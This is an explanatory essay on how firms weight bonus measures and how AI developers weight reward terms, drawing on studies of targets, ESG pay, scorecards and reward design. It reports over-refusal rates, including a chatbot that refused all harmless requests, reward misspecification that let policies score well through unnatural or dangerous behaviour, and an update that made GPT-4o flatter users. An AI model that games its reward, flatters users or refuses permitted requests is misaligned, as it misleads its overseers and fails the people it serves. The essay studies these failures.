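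Suppose a bank promises its branch manager £10,000 for hitting her profit target and £6,000 for hitting her satisfaction target, and each measure has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. If she expects to finish 20 points above the profit target, she has a 98% chance of hitting it. One more point of profit raises that chance by about half a percentage point, which is worth £54 to her. If her chance of hitting the satisfaction target is 50%, one more point there is worth £239, so the measure with the smaller weight gives her more than four times the incentive.

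A very hard profit target would have the same effect. If she expected to finish 20 points below it, her chance of meeting it would be 2%, and another point of profit would again be worth £54. She could expect to earn about £9,770 with the easy target and £230 with the hard one. A firm can therefore get the same effort from either target and choose between them according to how much it needs to pay.

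The model's main prediction is that heavy weights go with easy targets at firms that fear losing their managers but cannot easily change salaries from year to year. Such a firm will prefer easy targets because they raise expected pay. If it raises the weight on an easy target and wants effort to stay the same, it has to make the target easier still. A firm with no such fear will prefer hard targets, and it has to pair a heavier weight with a harder target.

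Matějka and Ray tested this with their surveys, carried out in 2011 and 2013. Respondents, most of them chief financial officers, estimated their chance of hitting each target and rated how strongly they agreed that keeping executives was the key aim of the bonus plan. Among those who disagreed most, an increase in the financial weight from 50% to 100% of the bonus was associated with a fall in the estimated chance of success from 71% to 64%. Among those who agreed most, the same increase was associated with a rise from 71% to 84%. Both results have the predicted sign, but the underlying correlations are small, about −0.09 and 0.18, and the first is only marginally significant. The surveys did not measure effort, so they test how firms set targets, not whether managers respond to them as the model predicts.

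The surveys show that firms make some targets harder than others. In plans with three targets, the estimated chance of meeting the easiest averaged 84%, compared with 61% for the hardest. Financial targets had a 69% chance on average, compared with 75% for operational targets such as quality and 79% for teamwork. Nonfinancial measures can therefore provide less incentive than their published weights suggest, if their targets are so easy that managers expect to meet them anyway.

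### Whether executives steer their own weights

The studies discussed so far assume that firms choose weights to serve the firm. *Are Incentive Contracts Rigged by Powerful CEOs?* (Morse, Nanda and Seru, 2011) argues that some powerful CEOs persuade their boards to shift weight towards whichever measures have turned out best.

The branch manager from the first section received a bonus of £17,300 because her training hours fell below the threshold and paid nothing. If head office had moved training's 20% weight to profit after seeing her results, profit would have paid £17,500 and satisfaction £4,800. Her bonus would have been £22,300 for the same work, without anyone falsifying a number. Morse and colleagues estimate from US data that such shifts account for at least 10% of the sensitivity of CEO pay to performance.

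Wan (2014), in *Incentive Contracts are not Rigged by Powerful CEOs*, disputes the inference. He argues that almost all firms change their contracts after the fact, and that the 2011 method attributes this general practice to powerful CEOs. He adds that such changes are consistent with good contracting, since a board might learn during the year that one measure reflects the CEO's work better than another. Morse, Nanda and Seru, in *Compensation Rigging by Powerful CEOs*, reply that good contracting cannot explain why firm value fell after the switches. The fall is their best evidence, since a board that was only correcting a poor formula should not make the company worth less. The dispute is partly about who changes the weights. On Wan's account, most firms' weights change after the fact, so the weights a firm announces at the start of the year may not be the ones that decide pay.

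This can be consistent with the 1997 study, in which Ittner and colleagues found no support for the idea that CEOs with more influence over the board are more likely to earn bonuses on nonfinancial measures. That study looked at which kinds of measure a contract uses, and a CEO who wants weight on the best result will sometimes want it on a financial measure. A CEO could therefore gain by moving weight every year without changing the average split between financial and nonfinancial measures.

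Matejka and colleagues' data are also evidence against the simpler idea that powerful CEOs prefer softer measures. CEOs who owned more of the company or had chaired it for at least ten years were less likely to leave, and firms where the CEO was less likely to leave used fewer nonfinancial measures. But in a separate test, the link with share ownership held only in loss-making firms.

Executives may also influence their targets. *ESG Overperformance* (Badawi and Bartlett, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Kim, Matějka and Park, which found that firms with more entrenched CEOs had easier earnings targets. It also cites a study of oil and gas companies by Atanasov, Black and Boutchkova, which found that executives hit targets more often when outsiders could not easily verify the measure. Executives were also more likely to land exactly on or just above such a target than to miss it narrowly, but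 this pattern disappeared at firms with better governance scores.

### Whether the measures lead to profit

The case for nonfinancial measures depends heavily on the claim that they predict later profit. A firm could test this with its own records, but Ittner and Larcker reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003 that few do. They had done field research at more than sixty companies and surveyed 297 senior executives. According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, fewer than 30% of the companies surveyed had drawn up a causal model like the chains that Kaplan and Norton recommend, and only 23% had built and verified one.

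The companies that had tested the links earned a return on assets 2.95 percentage points higher, on average, than those that had not, and a return on equity 5.14 points higher. Testing may not be the cause, because well-run companies may be more likely to do this analysis, or profitable ones better able to pay for it.

Ittner and Larcker's cases show what can go wrong when firms don't test their measures. One company set a target of 100% customer satisfaction and later found that fully satisfied customers spent no more than customers who were 80% satisfied. A home finance company built an "executive dashboard" of nearly 300 measures. Ittner and Larcker judged that 70% of companies used measures without statistical validity or reliability, such as simple satisfaction surveys on a five-point scale. They warn that without testing, managers can choose measures that raise their own bonuses.

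These findings weaken the case that firms' weights reflect what they have learned from experience. If a firm has never checked whether satisfaction raises profit, its 30% weight on satisfaction is a guess, even if it has used that weight for years.

### Environmental and social measures in executive pay

Over the past two decades many large companies have added environmental, social and governance (ESG) measures to executive pay, such as carbon emissions, workplace injuries and the share of women in senior jobs. One earlier study found such measures at 12% of S&P 500 companies in 2004 and 37% in 2013. Badawi and Bartlett found them at 315 of the 500 (63%) in filings for the 2023 season. Research assistants coded the filings by hand, and the researchers checked the coding with a language model.

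The weights on ESG measures were small. At companies that disclosed them, they averaged 14.9% of the CEO's annual bonus, with a median of 10%. The annual bonus was under a fifth of the CEO's target pay, so ESG measures determined about 2.5% of the total. Only 48 companies also used them in long-term share awards, which make up most of a CEO's pay.

Badawi and Bartlett then compared how companies did against their ESG and financial targets in the annual bonus plan.

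| Result against annual targets | ESG targets | Financial targets |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a clear result | 247 | 479 |
| Met or exceeded every target | 188 (76%) | 212 (44%) |
| Missed some but not all | 53 (21%) | 160 (33%) |
| Missed every target | 6 (2%) | 107 (22%) |

Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, is one of their examples. In fiscal 2022 the board based 10% of his $7.5 million target bonus on culture, diversity and sustainability, and paid 165% of that part, about $1.24 million. Its reasons included increases in the proportion of Asian, Hispanic and Black employees, though no group's share of the workforce rose by more than one percentage point. The following year it paid 110%, citing among other things the dignity with which the company had carried out layoffs.

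Badawi and Bartlett think success rates were probably high because the ESG targets were easy, rather than because companies worked to hit hard ones. Companies that met all their ESG targets had no better ratings from three ESG rating agencies, before or afterwards. Their shareholders also cast more votes against executive pay, which did not happen at companies that met all their financial targets.

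Neither test is decisive. The ratings may be poor measures of ESG performance, as Badawi and Bartlett concede, and some shareholders may vote against ESG pay because they dislike it in principle. Companies with more entrenched CEOs or weaker governance scores also did not meet their ESG targets more often than others, which is evidence against poor oversight as the explanation for the results.

Their evidence on missed targets is more persuasive. Of the 59 companies that missed at least one ESG target, over a third missed one on worker safety, typically measured by the injury rate that companies must report to the US workplace safety regulator. Companies thus tended to miss targets whose measures were public and standardised. The gap between ESG and financial targets may be wider than the table shows, because 57 companies with ESG measures in their annual plans described the results too vaguely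 to classify.

Financial targets are not always demanding either. About 70% of companies paid more than the target amount on earlier long-term share awards without an ESG component. Of those companies, 30% had share returns below the market index over the previous three years.

### The retreat from diversity measures

The share of large companies with an ESG measure has barely moved since then, but the mix has changed. Tonello, Hodgson and Jones, in *ESG Performance Metrics in Executive Compensation Strategies*, found ESG measures at more than three-quarters of S&P 500 companies in 2024 filings, up from two-thirds in 2021. The consultancy WTW still put the share at three-quarters in 2025, according to a press release reposted by Quiver Quantitative.

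Diversity measures became much less common over the same period, though estimates of the decline vary. WTW found them at 34% of S&P 500 companies in 2025, down from 55% a year earlier, and Governance Intelligence put the figure at 35%. Kerber (2025), in *Under pressure, U.S. companies back off DEI pay metrics*, reported that another consultancy, Farient Advisors, counted only 22%, down from 52% in 2024 and a peak of 57% in 2023. The consultancies may define a diversity measure differently, or some may count the plan for the year just ended and others the plan for the year ahead.

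These changes followed political and legal pressure in the United States, including executive orders from President Trump. WTW's *Incentives on responsible business practices and sustainability remain as ESG reframing continue* (2026) found a much smaller fall in Europe, from 59% to 56%, although another 18% of European companies had disclosed plans to drop diversity measures from their 2025 plans. Nothing suggests that diversity figures became noisier or less related to profit in those years. Companies changed the weights because being seen to use the measures had become riskier, a factor that contract theory's formulas do not include.

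Some of the decline comes from companies relabelling goals. Corporate Board Member's *Security, DEI And Tariffs* reports that only 6% of companies filing in late 2025 and early 2026 kept an explicit diversity goal, compared with 35% of the early filers in the previous year's study. But 36% had relabelled a diversity or ESG goal, while 14% had removed one. A relabelled goal may reward much the same behaviour, so counts based on the word "diversity" probably exaggerate how much incentives changed.

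Environmental measures are now declining too. Hodgson and Jones found fewer broad ESG, environmental and workforce measures in 2025, and more use of cash flow, expense and governance measures and of board discretion. *ESG Pay Metrics are Out, But What's In?* (proxypro, 2026), a newsletter article, looked at the 80 S&P 100 companies that had filed by then and found that they had removed sustainability measures more often than any other kind. It discusses Airbnb, whose executives scored 100% in every category in 2025 and nearly as much in 2024. For 2026, Airbnb reduced the measures in its annual plan to revenue growth and margins.

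## How AI developers choose reward terms and set their weights

AI developers mostly set reward weights by choosing values, training a policy, looking at what it does and adjusting the values. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from work on simulated robots, cars and games, because researchers in those areas publish their rewards more often than chatbot companies do.

Reward terms come from a few sources. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes three for language models. The first is a reward model, a separate network that developers train on comparisons of responses to give preferred responses higher scores. The second is rule-based checks, such as whether code passes its tests. The third is judge models, language models that developers ask to grade a response. These scores have no common unit, so a developer who adds them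 has to decide how much each one counts.

### Trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people design rewards this way. Most were graduate students at US research universities, and each had an hour to train a simulated creature in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The creature can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Its goal is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants wrote the reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

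The problem needed no auxiliary terms, since every available algorithm could learn from a reward only for not being hungry. Even so, 97% of the participants added rewards or penalties for other things, and 53% submitted numbers under which the behaviour that earned the most reward was wrong in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Each number is a sensible judgment of how good that state is. But over 200 steps the agent does best by staying at the water and drinking, which reliably earns 0.3 per step, because a trip to the food risks thirst and −1 for each step back. Most participants (83%) judged the states one by one like this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

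Language models usually receive one score at the end of a response, so there is less room for this mistake. Another finding carries over more easily. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 versions of the four numbers by how well the trained creature did, changed one setting of the learning algorithm, and ranked them again. The rank correlation between the two lists was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had written. Of the six correlations between pairs of algorithms, the highest was 0.25 and the others were 0.13 or lower. A reward that works well with one algorithm may therefore work badly with another.

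Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the participants they could assess had fitted their reward too closely to their own set-up. Their definition is broad, counting anyone who discarded a reward that would have done clearly better than their final one under any of three standard algorithms, even an algorithm the participant wasn't using. They acknowledge that all these results come from a single toy problem.

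Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *RHYVE* that the best reward can also change during training. They trained a simulated robot arm on a cabinet task with three candidate rewards. At several points they copied the partly trained policy, trained each copy briefly under a different reward and compared the copies. Early on, the comparison was unstable or favoured a reward that gave credit for partial progress. Later, it favoured a reward closer to the real task. Starting with the partial-progress reward and switching to the later one after a short warm-up gave an average peak success score of 0.39 over eight runs, compared with 0.22 for using the later reward throughout. But a warm-up twice as long gave only 0.23, and results varied widely between runs, so the experiment is better evidence that timing matters than that any particular schedule works.

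### The implied exchange rate

Weights also set the rate at which one term can make up for another, whether or not the developer thinks of them that way. In a weighted sum, $w_1/w_2$ extra units of the second term make up for the loss of one unit of the first. With the earlier weights of 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for brevity, a policy gains as much from shortening seven long answers as from correcting three wrong ones. The branch manager's plan also has such a rate, since three percentage points of profit earn her the same as five of customer satisfaction. Her rate applies only between the threshold and the maximum of each measure, while a plain sum has no such limits.

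Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used this kind of reasoning to check published rewards for self-driving cars, studying ten papers closely. In one, a car is trained to get through a simulated roundabout. Every tenth of a second, it earns a reward equal to its speed in metres per second, up to 5, beyond which the reward falls. It loses 0.1 for the time passed, 10 for a collision, 1 for leaving its lane and a small amount for steering.

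At 5 metres per second, the car covers half a metre in each tenth of a second and receives a reward of 4.9, or 9.8 per metre. A crash that takes it out of its lane brings a penalty of 11, so the reward for about 1.1 metres of driving offsets a crash.

A crash also ends the drive, so the car loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route. Knox and colleagues assume a route of 125 metres, on which a complete drive earns 1,225 and a drive that ends in a crash at the halfway point earns 601.5. Almost all of that difference comes from the lost distance, since a crash one metre before the end would lower the total by only about 21. A parked car collects the time penalty until the 50-second limit and finishes on −50, so under this reward driving to a certain crash scores higher than staying parked.

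Knox and colleagues could test nine of the ten rewards in this way, and seven of them, including one for a racing video game, scored the crash above staying parked. The other two scored driving above parking only if the car crashed less than once every 0.11 km and once every 1.02 km, respectively. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that even the stricter reward would score driving above parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

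Developers keep these penalties small because an untrained policy crashes constantly and may learn to stand still if the penalty is large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low weight on crashes and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. They also suggest expressing every term in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. The US Department of Transportation already puts a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death, equal to $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. However, the researchers knew of no driving project that had used money as its training objective.

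In a 2021 study, researchers who had published rewards for autonomous driving were asked how they had arrived at them, and all eight who answered had adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that work on autonomous driving still gives too little attention to how a reward combines conflicting goals.

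### Fitting weights to ranked examples

Developers may find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to assign a value to a crash or a rude answer. Mu, Helyar and colleagues built a reward on this idea in the OpenAI paper *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They wanted a chatbot that politely declines dangerous requests but still answers harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

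The developers began by writing propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. A language model judges whether each proposition is true of the response, and the probability it gives to "yes" is used as a score between 0 and 1. The developers also set rules for which combinations of propositions are ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each kind of request. The probability that the response falls into each class is also an input, giving 18 to 23 numbers per response, depending on the kind of request.

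The total reward is a sum,

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c),$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $c$ is the response, $\phi_i$ are the numbers from the grader and $w_i$ are their weights. $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model that OpenAI trained on people's judgements of helpfulness alone.

To find the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response containing the forbidden material. The rules ranked the four. An algorithm then adjusted the weights to reduce the following penalty, averaged over all pairs in which $c_a$ ranks above $c_b$:

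$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\bigr).$$

The penalty for a pair disappears once the better response scores at least 1 more than the worse one.

In an invented example, the helpfulness model gives a polite refusal 0.5, a judgemental refusal 0.6 and a dangerous answer 2.0. Only two propositions matter, "refuses" and "judgemental", and the grader is always certain. For the polite refusal to beat the judgemental one by 1, the weight on "judgemental" must be −1.1 or lower. If it is −1.1, the weight on "refuses" must be at least 3.5 for the judgemental refusal to beat the dangerous answer by 1. With weights of −1.1 and 3.5, the three responses score 4.0, 3.0 and 2.0.

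If the helpfulness model had given the dangerous answer 5.0, the weight on refusing would have needed to be 6.5. A fitted weight therefore depends on how strongly the other term favours the wrong response, so it doesn't measure how much OpenAI values refusals. The ranking also leaves out severity. The fit requires the same minimum gap between a polite and a rude refusal as between a rude refusal and dangerous instructions.

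Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, so a developer can repeat it when the rules change. Most of the human work went into the grader. Researchers labelled 518 responses by hand and used them to improve its instructions. The smallest model they tried as the grader judged the propositions correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%.

Members of the team then compared three chatbots without knowing which was which.

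| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With safety data from human annotators | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based reward has the better combined score, but that score weights the two columns equally, which is another implied exchange rate. A developer who cared much more about dangerous content than about needless refusals could reasonably choose the chatbot with human safety data.

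Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response down to −1 for one with disallowed content, and in one version they multiplied these weights by ten. The hand-set weights generally led to more needless refusals than the fitted ones. But the tenfold version was about as safe as the chatbot trained with human data and refused far fewer harmless requests, so crude weights were usable.

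In the researchers' first attempt with human data, the chatbot refused every harmless request in the test, which shows that a reward can contain a weight nobody chose. Annotators had included too few bad refusals among the examples for harmless requests, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's examples. The researchers had to add refusals to the data by hand to make the comparison fair.

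### Importance labels on a rubric

Mu and colleagues expect their method to be harder to use for subjective work, such as writing a good essay. One option for such tasks is a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular question, each with a label such as "essential", "important" or "optional". This lets a doctor or a lawyer say what matters without choosing numbers, but somebody still has to turn the labels into weights.

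Suppose a developer gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.6 and the least important 0.2. A patient describes a heart attack, and the rubric marks "call an ambulance" as essential and two other pieces of advice as important. An answer that gives only the other advice scores 1.2, and an answer that says only to call an ambulance scores 1.0. To prevent this, the essential criterion has to outweigh all the others together, which is difficult if the rubric is long. The developer can also have a judge model give the answer a single score based on the whole rubric, in which case nobody sets the weights explicitly.

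### Language models that write the reward

Developers can also leave all the trial and error to a language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, compares six such methods on simulated robots. The language model reads a description of the task and writes several rewards as short programs. The system trains a policy on each, and the language model revises the most promising reward based on the results. In one run of a method called Eureka, the language model wrote eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button. The success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

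Most of the rewards that these systems write are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. The researchers think this is why extra rounds bring less and less improvement. They also tested 30 variations of the methods, and only four clearly helped. Automation speeds up the trial and error that reward design still requires.

The search also needs a score to optimize. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained robots and rated how natural the movement looked. Of 67 policies trained to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. A hand-written program that made the robot hop backwards scored about as well. On another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's arm scored well even though it once pressed with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters is a very small sample,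 but few people would disagree with them about these cases. In these tests, the search found weights that raised the benchmark score without accounting for anything the benchmark left out.

### What bonus weights and reward weights have in common

Some influences on bonus weights have counterparts in AI training. In contract theory, a noisy measure should get a small weight because the employer has to compensate employees for the risk of bad luck. A policy needs no such compensation, but when a developer fits weights to ranked examples, a proposition that the grader often gets wrong should still get a small weight because it does little to separate good responses from bad ones. Mu and colleagues mostly dealt with noise by improving the grader.

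A firm's strategy corresponds to the developer's written policy on how the model should behave. Mu and colleagues took such a policy as given and derived the ranking, and hence the weights, from it. Reward terms for partial progress are a rough equivalent of the "line of sight" between a worker's actions and the bonus. Developers add them because a model that almost never succeeds learns almost nothing from a reward for success alone.

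It is less clear whether the trained model has anything like a CEO's influence over the weights, since it cannot lobby a board. But in a method that Yang and colleagues describe, an earlier version of the model being trained supplies the preference labels, and Mu and colleagues used a grader closely related to the chatbot it graded. Such arrangements could bias a reward towards what the model already does, without the model intending it. Developers also revise weights after seeing the results, as Wan says most firms do.

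Other influences on bonus plans have no counterpart in AI training. Firms choose easy targets or softer measures partly because they fear losing their managers, a risk that developers don't face with a policy. Firms also take account of unions and of what they can afford to pay, whereas a high reward costs an AI developer nothing.

Outside pressure probably does affect rewards, since a new law or a public scandal can change which requests a chatbot should refuse. This is hard to study, because researchers can count diversity measures in company filings year by year but have no similar record for rewards. Even in academic work on driving, Knox and colleagues found a full description of the training problem in only one of the ten papers they reviewed, and for the other nine they had to write to the researchers. Mu and colleagues published their code, but with an example content policy that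 they say does not reflect any real one. OpenAI's 2025 explanation of why an update had made GPT-4o flatter users named a new reward term based on user ratings but did not give its weight. Outsiders therefore cannot work out the exchange rates in a commercial chatbot's reward as Knox and colleagues did for driving.

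## Scoring by formula and scoring by judgement

A firm that does not want to fix its weights in advance can let each manager's superior decide how to combine the measures. AI developers can similarly have a judge model give one overall score instead of adding up several separate ones. Both methods still involve weights, since ranking two mixed sets of results means trading one measure against another, but nobody has written the weights down, so researchers have to infer them from the scores.

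### Why a list of measures is not a score

In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), Jensen's complaint that a scorecard "gives no score" was part of a larger argument about what companies are for. He argued that nobody can maximise in more than one direction at once. A branch manager with no rule for weighing profit against customer satisfaction will still choose between them, and she can defend almost any choice by pointing to the measure it improved. Jensen thought managers could learn a good deal from a scorecard about what drives value, but that a firm cannot judge them by it until somebody decides how the measures trade off.

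A list of measures without weights can rank two managers only if one of them is ahead on every measure, and this quickly becomes less likely as measures are added. If the measures vary independently and there are no ties, one manager is ahead on everything half the time with two measures, one time in eight with four, and about once in 17 million with 25.

Real measures overlap less than one might expect. Meyer (2002), in *Rethinking Performance Measurement*, points out that across large numbers of firms, profitability, market share, customer satisfaction and operating efficiency are only weakly correlated, and sometimes negatively. If they rose and fell together, one would be enough and nobody would need a scorecard. Because they diverge, a scorecard is informative, but the missing weights also matter.

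Meyer thinks neither way of weighting the measures works well. People will game a formula, and if superiors combine the measures by judgement, people will not understand how their results turn into pay. Kaplan himself has said that firms should hesitate before linking a scorecard to pay, and should first run the measures for several months or even a year to check that they are the right ones and that the data are sound. Meyer replies that this treats the problem as one of finding the right measures, when even the right ones would still have to be combined into a single assessment.

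### A bank that left the weights to superiors

In *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures* (2003), Ittner, Larcker and Meyer studied a plan scored by judgement at a leading international retail bank, which they call Global Financial Services. This is the bank mentioned earlier that rated its branch managers every quarter on 25 to 36 items. It paid them by formula from 1993 to 1995, under a plan it kept revising, and by 1996 its US retail business had a balanced scorecard.

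The items fell into six categories: financial results, carrying out the strategy, customers, control, people and standards. A superior rated each category and then gave an overall rating, which determined the bonus. The bank did not tell superiors how much each category should count, so the researchers examined several years of the plan to see which measures the ratings and bonuses followed.

They began with predictions from economic theory and from psychological research on judgement. Economic theory, as in the models of sensitivity and noise described earlier, implies that more weight will go to measures that predict later profit and to measures that a superior cannot manipulate. The psychological research implies that more weight will go to whatever is easiest to grasp and compare. Martin summarises how accurate the predictions were.

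| Measures expected to carry more weight | Source of the prediction | Result at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfinancial measures that better predict financial results | Economic | Failed |
| Objective rather than subjective | Economic and psychological | Held for financial and customer measures, not for strategy measures |
| Results rather than the inputs that drive them | Psychological | Held for financial measures, not for strategy measures |
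| External rather than internal | Psychological | Held for financial and customer measures, not for strategy measures |
| Built from several indicators rather than one item | Psychological | Held for financial and customer measures, not for strategy measures |
| With a target rather than without | Psychological | Held |
| Financial or nonfinancial (no direction predicted) | Psychological | Financial measures carried more weight |

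Ittner, Larcker and Meyer conclude that psychology explains the superiors' behaviour at least as well as economics does. The table supports a weaker claim. Both theories make the prediction about objective measures, so its partial success cannot favour either. Several of the psychological predictions also succeeded and failed in the same places, which may mean that they reflect the same effect. A bank's revenue figure is an objective, external measure of results and is usually tied to a target, so a study of one scorecard can hardly show which of those qualities attracted the superiors' attention.

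The failed prediction is more telling, because it comes from economics alone and is close to the reason for having a scorecard. Superiors ignored some measures that predicted the branches' later financial performance and gave weight to others that predicted nothing the bank wanted. They may not have known which measures were predictive. Ittner and Larcker found elsewhere that few firms test the links between their measures, and a superior with thirty items and a quarterly deadline is unlikely to test them.

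Superiors also considered factors that were not on the scorecard, left out measures that were, and changed their criteria from quarter to quarter. Many branch managers complained of favouritism and said they did not know what the bank was judging them on. The bank eventually abandoned the plan and went back to a formula, this time based almost entirely on revenue.

The complaints do not prove favouritism, because a branch manager with a low rating and no calculation to check cannot tell a biased superior from one with a good reason. The study does not compare the branches with similar ones scored by formula, so it does not show whether judgement made them perform worse. The new formula was less balanced than the system it replaced. Superiors had already put most of the weight on financial results, and the formula made that weighting official.

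The study also covers only bonuses. *Incentive Instruments and the Weighting of Performance Measures* (2021) uses records from a car dealership company to compare bonuses with merit raises and promotions. Financial measures counted for more in bonuses, but nonfinancial ones counted for more in raises and promotions. If superiors at the bank did the same, a branch manager with happy customers might have earned little extra that quarter but still been the first choice to run a bigger branch.

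### What evaluators do with a mixed set of results

The superiors' preference for objective measures could have been sensible, because a subjective rating at the bank was only as good as the person who gave it, and that person might have had favourites. To test whether such a preference is sensible or biased, an experimenter has to give people objective and subjective measures that are equally trustworthy.

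In *Differential Weighting of Objective Versus Subjective Measures in Performance Evaluation* (2016), Dai, Kuang and Tang asked 71 working managers on a weekend business course at a Chinese university to play the human resources director of a medical wholesaler. Each rated the managers of two similar distribution centres from 0 to 100. The two had performed equally well on delivery. One had beaten the targets by about 10% on two measures from company records, such as the use of warehouse capacity, and by about 5% on two measures that a regional vice president had scored by judgement. The other had beaten them by about 5% on the recorded measures and about 10% on the judged ones. The researchers told the participants that the vice president's past ratings had been about as accurate and reliable as the records.

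If participants had taken that at face value, the two managers should have received the same score. The one who did better on the recorded measures averaged 82.5, and the other 80.8. This 1.7-point difference was statistically significant but small, and it varied widely between participants (its standard deviation was 6.3), so many probably rated the other manager higher.

Warehouse use may be easier to picture than "emergency and complexity management", one of the judged measures, so a second experiment with 40 managers used the same measure, innovation, in both conditions and changed only the source of the score. When the vice president scored innovation, the manager who was stronger on it and weaker on warehouse use came out 1.8 points behind. When the score came from project records, the same manager came out 1.9 points ahead. Neither gap is statistically significant, and the difference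 between the two conditions is only marginally so (p = 0.066, one-tailed), so most of the evidence comes from the first experiment.

Dai and colleagues attribute the tilt to "lay scientism", the habit of treating anything from a data system as more scientific than anything from a person. They cite an earlier study of shoppers choosing between two stereos. When power was presented as a technical figure and richness of sound as a matter of experience, most chose the more powerful model, though they expected to enjoy the richer-sounding one more. A simpler explanation is that Dai's participants did not believe the instructions. Someone who has spent years watching bosses rate their subordinates may reasonably trust that experience over one sentence on a handout. Either way, measures scored by judgement count for less than the firm intended.

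Lipe and Salterio (2000) tested another shortcut, in which evaluators rely on measures common to all of a firm's divisions and neglect those unique to one division's strategy. For example, a clothing company might track return on sales in every division but store design only in the chain that competes on it. As Taylor (2004) describes the experiment, 58 MBA students each received the strategies, targets and scorecards of two clothing divisions and rated both managers. The researchers varied which division did better on the common measures and, separately, which did better on the unique ones. Strong results on the common measures raised a manager's rating, but strong results on the unique measures had no comparable effect.

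Taylor takes this as evidence that people fall back on financial measures, because those are usually the common ones. But the experiment varied whether measures were common or unique, so it applies to financial measures only in firms where those are the common ones. The finding is still awkward for Kaplan and Norton, who want each unit to have measures that fit its own strategy, because the evaluators dropped those measures.

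Not every study gets this result. Gagne, Hollister and Tully (2006), in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, found that evaluators used both kinds of measure, and note that the performance gaps in the earlier experiment were small. An evaluator who sees two divisions differ by a few per cent on an unfamiliar measure may not know whether the gap is large, whereas common measures come with a built-in comparison. If this explains the earlier result, the problem could be fixed by giving evaluators some sense of scale, which is easier than changing how they think.

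Experience does not seem to remove the problem. Rich (2007), in *Interpreting the balanced scorecard*, asked experienced managers to make comparisons using scorecards without weights. The managers applied their own weights, tended not to use all the measures, and did not always decide in line with what they had called important at the start. So a firm cannot find out how its superiors weigh results by asking them. It has to infer the weights from their ratings, as the bank's researchers did.

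Some of the weights people use are not constant. In an experiment reported in Newswise's *Evaluators of employees tend to favor financial performance*, participants appraised two bank managers, one stronger on financial results and the other on social responsibility. They penalised the manager who fell short in the area they cared about more than they rewarded the one who did well in it. A weighted sum cannot reproduce this asymmetry, because it gives a point above target the same weight as a point below. *Subjective Weighting Under Organisational Interdependence Conditions* (Ruggeri, 2012) found that supervisors followed agency theory when the units they judged were largely independent, but not when the units depended heavily on one another, where concerns about fairness seem to have mattered more.

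### What judgement can add

None of this shows that firms should do without judgement. The argument for judgement starts from Holmstrom's result that even a vague impression of someone's diligence has some value. Many such impressions could never go into a contract, because no court or auditor could verify them.

Gibbons and Kaplan, in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, suggest using the impression to adjust the weights on the formal measures. In a simplified version of their notation, pay is

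$$w = s + bp + \beta(\sigma)\,p,$$

where $s$ is salary, $p$ is measured performance and $b$ is a fixed bonus rate. The last term is an extra rate that depends on $\sigma$, something that both the superior and the manager can see but that an outsider cannot verify.

The branch manager from the first section fell 20 hours short of the training threshold and so missed a £2,000 payment. If she had got her staff to click through a 20-hour online course in one afternoon on the last day of the year, a formula would have paid her the £2,000. A superior who saw the log, and knew that she understood what it showed, could cut the rate on training for that quarter, and she could hardly claim to be surprised.

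The argument depends on both the superior and the manager seeing $\sigma$. If only the superior sees it, the manager has to trust the superior's explanation of why her rate fell, and the superior has some reason to understate her work when money is tight. The bank's branch managers suspected roughly this. Gibbons and Kaplan sketch the model without solving it. They also argue that a firm should build its scorecard internally, because everyone learns how superiors will use the measures by arguing over them. Their main evidence is a remark by Brian Baker, the chief executive of Mobil's US marketing and refining business, that a competitor could take his company's scorecard and get nothing from it. Baker is describing his own programme, so this is weak evidence, but it does fit the bank, where superiors and branch managers apparently never agreed on what the ratings meant.

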